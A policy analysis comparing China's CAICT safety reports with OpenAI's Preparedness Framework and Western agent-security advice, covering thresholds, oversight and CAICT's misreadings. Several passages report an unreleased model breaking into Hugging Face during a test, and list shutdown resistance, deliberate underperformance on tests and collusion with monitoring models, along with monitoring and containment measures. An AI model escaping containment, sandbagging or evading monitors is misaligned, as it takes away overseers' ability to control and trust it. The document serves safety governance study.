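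Some AI flaws need a more detailed record than others. If an agent's software accepts commands without a password, the developer can correct the code and tell users which version is safe. A prompt that misleads the agent once in 20 attempts is harder to document. The record would need to include the model, its settings and tools, and the number of trials. Otherwise, others may fail to reproduce the flaw and wrongly conclude that it is gone.

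A fix is also harder to confirm, because after further training the reported prompt may stop working while the same instruction still works in different words. Before closing such a case, CAICT should ask for tests with new wording, preferably run by someone who did not work on the fix.

### One institute in several roles

CAICT arguably has too many roles in this system. It helps write standards, runs the tests and brings together the companies whose products it tests. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general, according to Secrss. In the industry report, CAICT lists a planned standard for testing the safety of large models among the priorities of the ministry's AI standards committee. If that standard follows CAICT's benchmark, CAICT will be judging companies by rules it largely wrote.

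CAICT may hesitate to embarrass companies whose cooperation it needs. A more serious danger is that if CAICT overlooks a kind of attack, its benchmark, advice and certificates could all fail to cover it, even if everyone acts in good faith. In the report on company agents, for example, 360 helped write the advice on evaluation and also supplied some of the success stories, including a bank's agents for customer service and loan approval.

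One argument for CAICT's close ties with companies is that they get companies to take part. When ChinAI checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, only CAICT's was still producing regular results. SuperCLUE-Safety had not added a new batch of models since January 2024, and the public page for Flames, from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. ChinAI partly credits the AIIA for CAICT's more regular results.

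Companies also face requirements that CAICT does not control. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and standards administration, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It comes through TC260, a separate committee for cybersecurity standards. The standard does not provide an independent check on CAICT's scores.

The argument about participation is a convincing reason for CAICT to bring companies together, but a much weaker reason to keep the results anonymous permanently. CAICT could give each company 90 days to fix the problems and then publish the model's name, its original score and its new one. Some companies might withdraw, but outsiders could still test any model that is available for download.

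Openness matters more because CAICT issues certificates. If it publicises only the products that passed, buyers will not know whether a missing product failed or never entered. Publishing a full list of entrants would solve this.

Finding what CAICT's tests miss would require a second laboratory. It could rerun a sample of CAICT's items to check the scoring, but it would also have to write its own items to test for anything CAICT's leave out. CAICT concedes that results from different institutions are hard to compare because their methods, data and measures differ. The two laboratories could avoid this problem by testing the same versions of the same models with both sets of items.

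## How does CAICT's emphasis differ from Western frontier-safety work on agents?

CAICT starts with the problems that keep companies from using AI well, such as false answers, leaked data and agents with too many permissions, while frontier-safety work starts with a few abilities that could help someone kill thousands of people or make AI hard to control. They differ most in what they measure and in when a developer must stop, but they largely agree on how to secure an ordinary office agent. CAICT also misreports some of OpenAI's rules and ratings, which makes it harder for its readers to compare the two approaches.

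### Five points of comparison

CAICT's 2026 safety report presents OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example for developers, which makes it a natural choice for comparison. The framework lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and how the company responds when a model has them. The table uses version 2, from April 2025, the version CAICT cites. The last column covers the Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents, which is also Western but deals with product security.

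| Question | CAICT | OpenAI, version 2 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm comes first? | Whatever holds back industrial use | Mass casualties or enormous economic damage | A misled or mistaken agent that leaks data or takes a harmful action |
| What do testers measure? | Harmful and false output; risk in a particular use | What a model can do with its refusals removed | How well agents resist attacks, though standard tests are lacking |
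| What triggers a halt? | A serious risk that the company cannot soon reduce | A capability threshold without adequate safeguards | No general rule |
| Who checks? | The company, with outside tests | An internal group, with outside testers in some cases | Each company, for the parts it controls |
| What should ordinary deployers do? | Follow a long list of measures | Almost nothing, since the framework binds OpenAI | Limit permissions, isolate agents, monitor them and keep logs |

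Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are based on the idea that safeguards should become stricter as models become more capable, but the three cover somewhat different dangers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework.

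### Which harm comes first?

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company closely tracks a danger only if it meets four other conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be something people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

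Most of CAICT's main concerns would fail this test. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can ruin a person's life, but it builds up over months. When an agent pays a false invoice, the damage is immediate but far too small to qualify. OpenAI deals with such harms through policies outside the framework.

In its 2024 report, CAICT included weapons among the risks to all humanity. In the 2026 report, it cites chemical and biological weapons as an example of a risk whose probability companies find hard to calculate. OpenAI has the same difficulty and partly addresses it by first assessing what the model can do. The company can use that assessment to decide when to take the possibility of an attack seriously, though not to calculate its probability.

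Western work on AI safety is also broader than OpenAI's framework. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, including jobs. It contains plenty that would be relevant to a Chinese company worried about unreliable agents.

Loss of control takes up less of even OpenAI's framework than its reputation suggests. Of the three areas it tracks, only AI self-improvement is mainly about keeping control, although OpenAI notes that a model with strong hacking skills could also escape monitoring. CAICT cites experiments on shutdown and test recognition, but the behaviour in them falls under OpenAI's "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. These categories include resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests,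 and undermining safeguards, for example by colluding with monitoring models.

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each risk area it tracks.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
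| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

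OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a set score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a closer investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff must describe how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well those safeguards work. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.

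OpenAI's procedure covers agents as well as models. An agent that substantially extends what AI can do must go through it, even if only OpenAI's staff will use the agent. A major new feature can also require a new assessment of an existing model. CAICT's commitments for Chinese companies include testing models but don't mention agents. A similar rule would make them stronger.

OpenAI's tests are very different from CAICT's. A model that knows a great deal about dangerous viruses but refuses every question about them would do well on a benchmark that counts harmful answers. OpenAI would test a version of that model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as the minimum an attacker could get from it. The same model could then reach OpenAI's High capability threshold.

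This matters particularly for models that anyone can download, including many of China's best. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing, so its original refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI says testers should retrain a model this way if the company plans to release its weights, the numbers that make up the model. CAICT's advice would be more useful to Alibaba or DeepSeek if it included the same test. A bank choosing a chatbot, however, will learn more from CAICT's kind of test, because its customers will use the model with the refusals in place.

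Abilities can also change quickly between assessments. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that a later OpenAI model scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity. A company that tested its models once a year could have missed this increase.

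The thresholds are less exact than they look. OpenAI has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice, and it combines test scores with general judgement. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* admits that the company's assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make a weapon. CAICT has no equivalent thresholds. Its FangSheng benchmark measures what agents can do, but its safety report does not connect any FangSheng score to a safeguard.

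### When must a developer stop?

Under version 2, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has decided what safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and still protect people better than the rival does.

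In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of version 2 raised two objections that proved important in 2026: OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical abilities, and only the cybersecurity thresholds require safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

That August, OpenAI paused work on its unreleased Astra model after concluding that it might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite the framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. During a test, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated that model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it.

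The threshold therefore did lead to a pause, which is good evidence that it had a practical effect, but it did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI's remedies were mostly containment measures. It introduced monitoring that checks every token a model produces and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which requires about 20% more computing. By November, it was training models without an internet connection. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of these measures would be familiar to CAICT's readers as access control and monitoring, though OpenAI applies them at an earlier stage.

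OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to document a structured argument for safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, so it may try dangerous actions long before its release. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration. CAICT asks for assessments at the start of a project, before launch and after major changes, but it has no comparable checkpoint within a training run.

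CAICT's rule is that a company should postpone or cancel a system if it cannot soon reduce a serious risk. This rule is broader because a hospital could apply it to an assistant that leaks records, even if the model is far too weak to concern OpenAI. It is also looser because the hospital would set its own acceptable level of risk.

### What CAICT left out of the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so.

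In December 2024, CAICT described the commitments fairly, including the risk thresholds, the promise to be open about managing frontier risks, and the pause in development and deployment if the risks were too great. In its 2026 report, CAICT says that 20 companies have signed and promised to complete specified tests before release, but it no longer mentions the thresholds or the pause.

CAICT's short summary leaves out the most demanding part of the commitments it describes, the duty to act on test results, and keeps only the promise to test. CAICT's own commitments also lack that duty, so a Chinese reader comparing the two sets from this report alone would think them more alike than they are.

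### Who checks the developers?

The main checks in OpenAI's framework come from inside the company. Its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Outside specialists may test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks outside testing is warranted and good testers are available. OpenAI (2024) notes in o1's system card that the British and American government institutes tested a version of the model before its release.

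Internal checks depend on the people who carry them out, and outsiders have trouble establishing even whether OpenAI's preparedness team still exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. CAICT's close ties with the companies it tests are a weakness, but OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the developer itself, which has an even greater interest in the outcome.

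China requires algorithm filings and security assessments, particularly for products that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2024, companies had filed nearly 2,500 algorithms for producing synthetic media. These requirements let officials object to a public chatbot before launch. But influence on the public is a poor criterion for agents, because a factory's purchasing agent can lose a lot of money without affecting public opinion.

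The United States and the European Union have moved towards compulsory rules for severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It now also supports mandatory national rules based on capability, and California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The industry began with voluntary thresholds and is now asking governments to enforce some of them, while CAICT still presents self-regulation as the quicker method.

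### Ordinary companies get similar advice

Western advice on running agents, however, differs little from CAICT's. The Frontier Model Forum tells companies to isolate agents, give them only the access they need, watch for unusual behaviour and have people confirm serious or irreversible actions. CAICT, AIIA and Peking University's researchers recommend much the same.

The Forum also shares the worry that people will approve requests without reading them, which can make confirmation only an illusion of oversight. It warns that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. CAICT and Peking University reached a similar conclusion about officials who review an agent's decisions.

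The Forum is clearer than CAICT about which protections a company can rely on. Filters and training are probabilistic, so they stop some attacks and miss others. Deterministic controls, such as a block on all outgoing messages, work the same way however cleverly an attacker phrases an instruction. CAICT mixes the two kinds in its three levels of guardrail without explaining the difference.

The brief also describes a test that CAICT's readers could use immediately, even at a small company without a security team. An agent is especially dangerous if it can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the usual route for stealing data. For example, a ban on sending files outside the company would remove the third ability from Zhao's office agent.

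The US standards institute, NIST, works on the same problems. It requested information on the security of AI agents, and Anthropic responded in March 2026. OpenAI also wants ordinary companies to do more. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The paper uses the Hugging Face break-in as evidence for one of its main arguments, although that failure began at OpenAI and most deployers will never run a test like the one that went wrong.

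### Has attention moved to industrial risks?

In its 2026 report, CAICT says that global AI governance changed profoundly in 2025, as attention moved from broad risks to the specific ones that hold back industrial use, and from principles to methods of regulation and assessment. This view determines what the rest of the report covers.

Governments were clearly more worried than before about slowing the AI industry down. France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit, while earlier hosts had used the word "safety". The Trump administration ordered a review of earlier AI policies, and the European Commission proposed lighter requirements and later deadlines for the AI Act.

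The renamed institutes are weaker evidence. CAICT says that Britain's AI Security Institute turned from broad risks to practical applications. But the British government said the new name reflected a focus on serious threats, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower focus has little to do with industrial adoption. America's institute did become the industry's main contact in government, as CAICT says, but OpenAI still names both institutes as partners in its work on biological risks.

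CAICT's report also contains examples that don't fit a general loss of interest in severe risks. New York adopted a law setting safety limits for the most advanced models. California passed a frontier transparency law, though it was weaker than the bill its governor had vetoed earlier. In July 2025, scientists meeting in Shanghai called for red lines on AI behaviour.

Surprisingly, CAICT itself had taken a different view in December 2024, when it wrote that international initiatives were paying more and more attention to future risks. It cited the 2023 Bletchley Declaration's warning that misuse or loss of control of frontier models could be catastrophic, and an OECD study that identified 38 possible future risks. Governments can change direction in 13 months, but CAICT does not explain why it changed its assessment. It would be fairer to say that governments became keener on adoption while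 work on severe risks continued, in some places with new legal force.

### How accurately does CAICT report OpenAI's work?

CAICT describes version 2 as having four risk areas and a medium-risk limit for release, but these come from the beta version that OpenAI published in December 2023. CAICT's footnote links to version 2, which has different rules.

OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no practical part in its work. It had also split the old autonomy category into several parts and moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories. The removal of persuasion attracted attention at the time. The headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) says that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

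The mistake matters most for persuasion. CAICT expects the origin and truthfulness of content to become the focus of safety work in the short and medium term. By listing persuasion among OpenAI's four areas, it suggests that OpenAI gives such risks similar importance. OpenAI had just removed them from its framework, so CAICT missed one of the clearest differences between its priorities and OpenAI's.

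The outdated release rule also conflicts with CAICT's praise, six pages later, for the controls on ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. That product rated "high", according to Axios, so under the rule as CAICT describes it, OpenAI should not have released it. Version 2 allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. Even the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, a condition that CAICT leaves out.

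The other error concerns o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from September 2024. In its 2024 report, CAICT says OpenAI admitted that o1 carried the highest level of risk on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated that risk medium, the second-lowest of four levels. Its other ratings were medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

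OpenAI gave o1 a medium rating because it found that the model could help experts, who already know a great deal, plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not think it could enable novices to make one. The top rating would have prevented OpenAI from releasing o1 or even developing it further.

CAICT cites a Chinese technology news site for its claim, and the error probably began with ambiguous wording in the press. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported that medium was the highest level OpenAI had ever given one of its models. Someone could easily shorten "the highest level so far" to "the highest level".

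The two mistakes do not suggest a consistent bias, since one makes o1 look more dangerous than OpenAI thought it was and the other makes OpenAI's release rule look stricter than it was. CAICT seems to have relied on old or second-hand accounts, although the original documents were freely available. Companies that want to copy a Western safeguard are better off reading those documents.

### Chinese work on frontier risks

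CAICT's priorities do not represent China's as a whole. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. It also warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and says developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training material.

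TC260's framework proposes a kind of capability threshold. The authorities would register systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reached a certain level, and those systems would need protection throughout their life cycle. TC260 does not set the level or say when a developer must stop, so its threshold is much less precise than OpenAI's. But it would apply to every developer, while OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

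Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT's partner on device agents, went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. These resemble Western thresholds, and Chinese developers can apply them without translating OpenAI's rules.

CAICT also borrows from frontier-safety research when it addresses developers. It recommends misleading a model about whether it is being trained, tested or used, so that the model cannot adjust its behaviour accordingly. It suggests disguising tests of dangerous abilities as ordinary tasks, an idea it takes from Apollo Research. It also proposes monitoring a model's written reasoning along with its output, a method it takes from OpenAI and LASR Labs. These are serious proposals, but they take up one paragraph, and CAICT does not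 say what a developer should do if a test finds deception.

### Why does the emphasis differ?

CAICT's industrial mandate is the most obvious explanation, since an institute with this task will naturally study the faults that make a bank or factory hesitate to use AI. But the mandate alone cannot explain the shift since 2024, because CAICT was under the same ministry then and wrote more about catastrophic risks. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, may have caused the change, though CAICT does not say so. Its 2026 report opens with the policy, and CAICT describes unsolved safety problems as a serious obstacle to the technology's benefits.

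China's content regulation explains other choices. Companies have to prevent illegal output, label synthetic media and complete filings, so they need tests for forbidden answers more urgently than tests of whether a model can help with AI research. This fits CAICT's benchmark, which puts legal red lines first. Regulation does not explain the advice on open ports or agents' permissions, which would make sense under almost any legal system. TC260 also writes about loss of control, even though it works under the same content rules.

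The difference in emphasis probably has more to do with the intended readers than with nationality. Many of CAICT's readers adapt a model that another company built, and CAICT devotes a chapter to finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications. A mine operator can stop a dispatch agent from sending vehicles into an occupied tunnel, but it cannot measure whether a model would help someone make a virus, and could do little about the result. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, gives advice much like CAICT's when it writes for companies that deploy agents. If nationality were the main cause, the Forum's brief should look more like OpenAI's framework.

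This explanation is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which CAICT thanks for their support. They build powerful models as well as use them, and anyone can download some of these models. CAICT could add a short chapter for these companies on which abilities to test with refusals removed and which results should delay a release.
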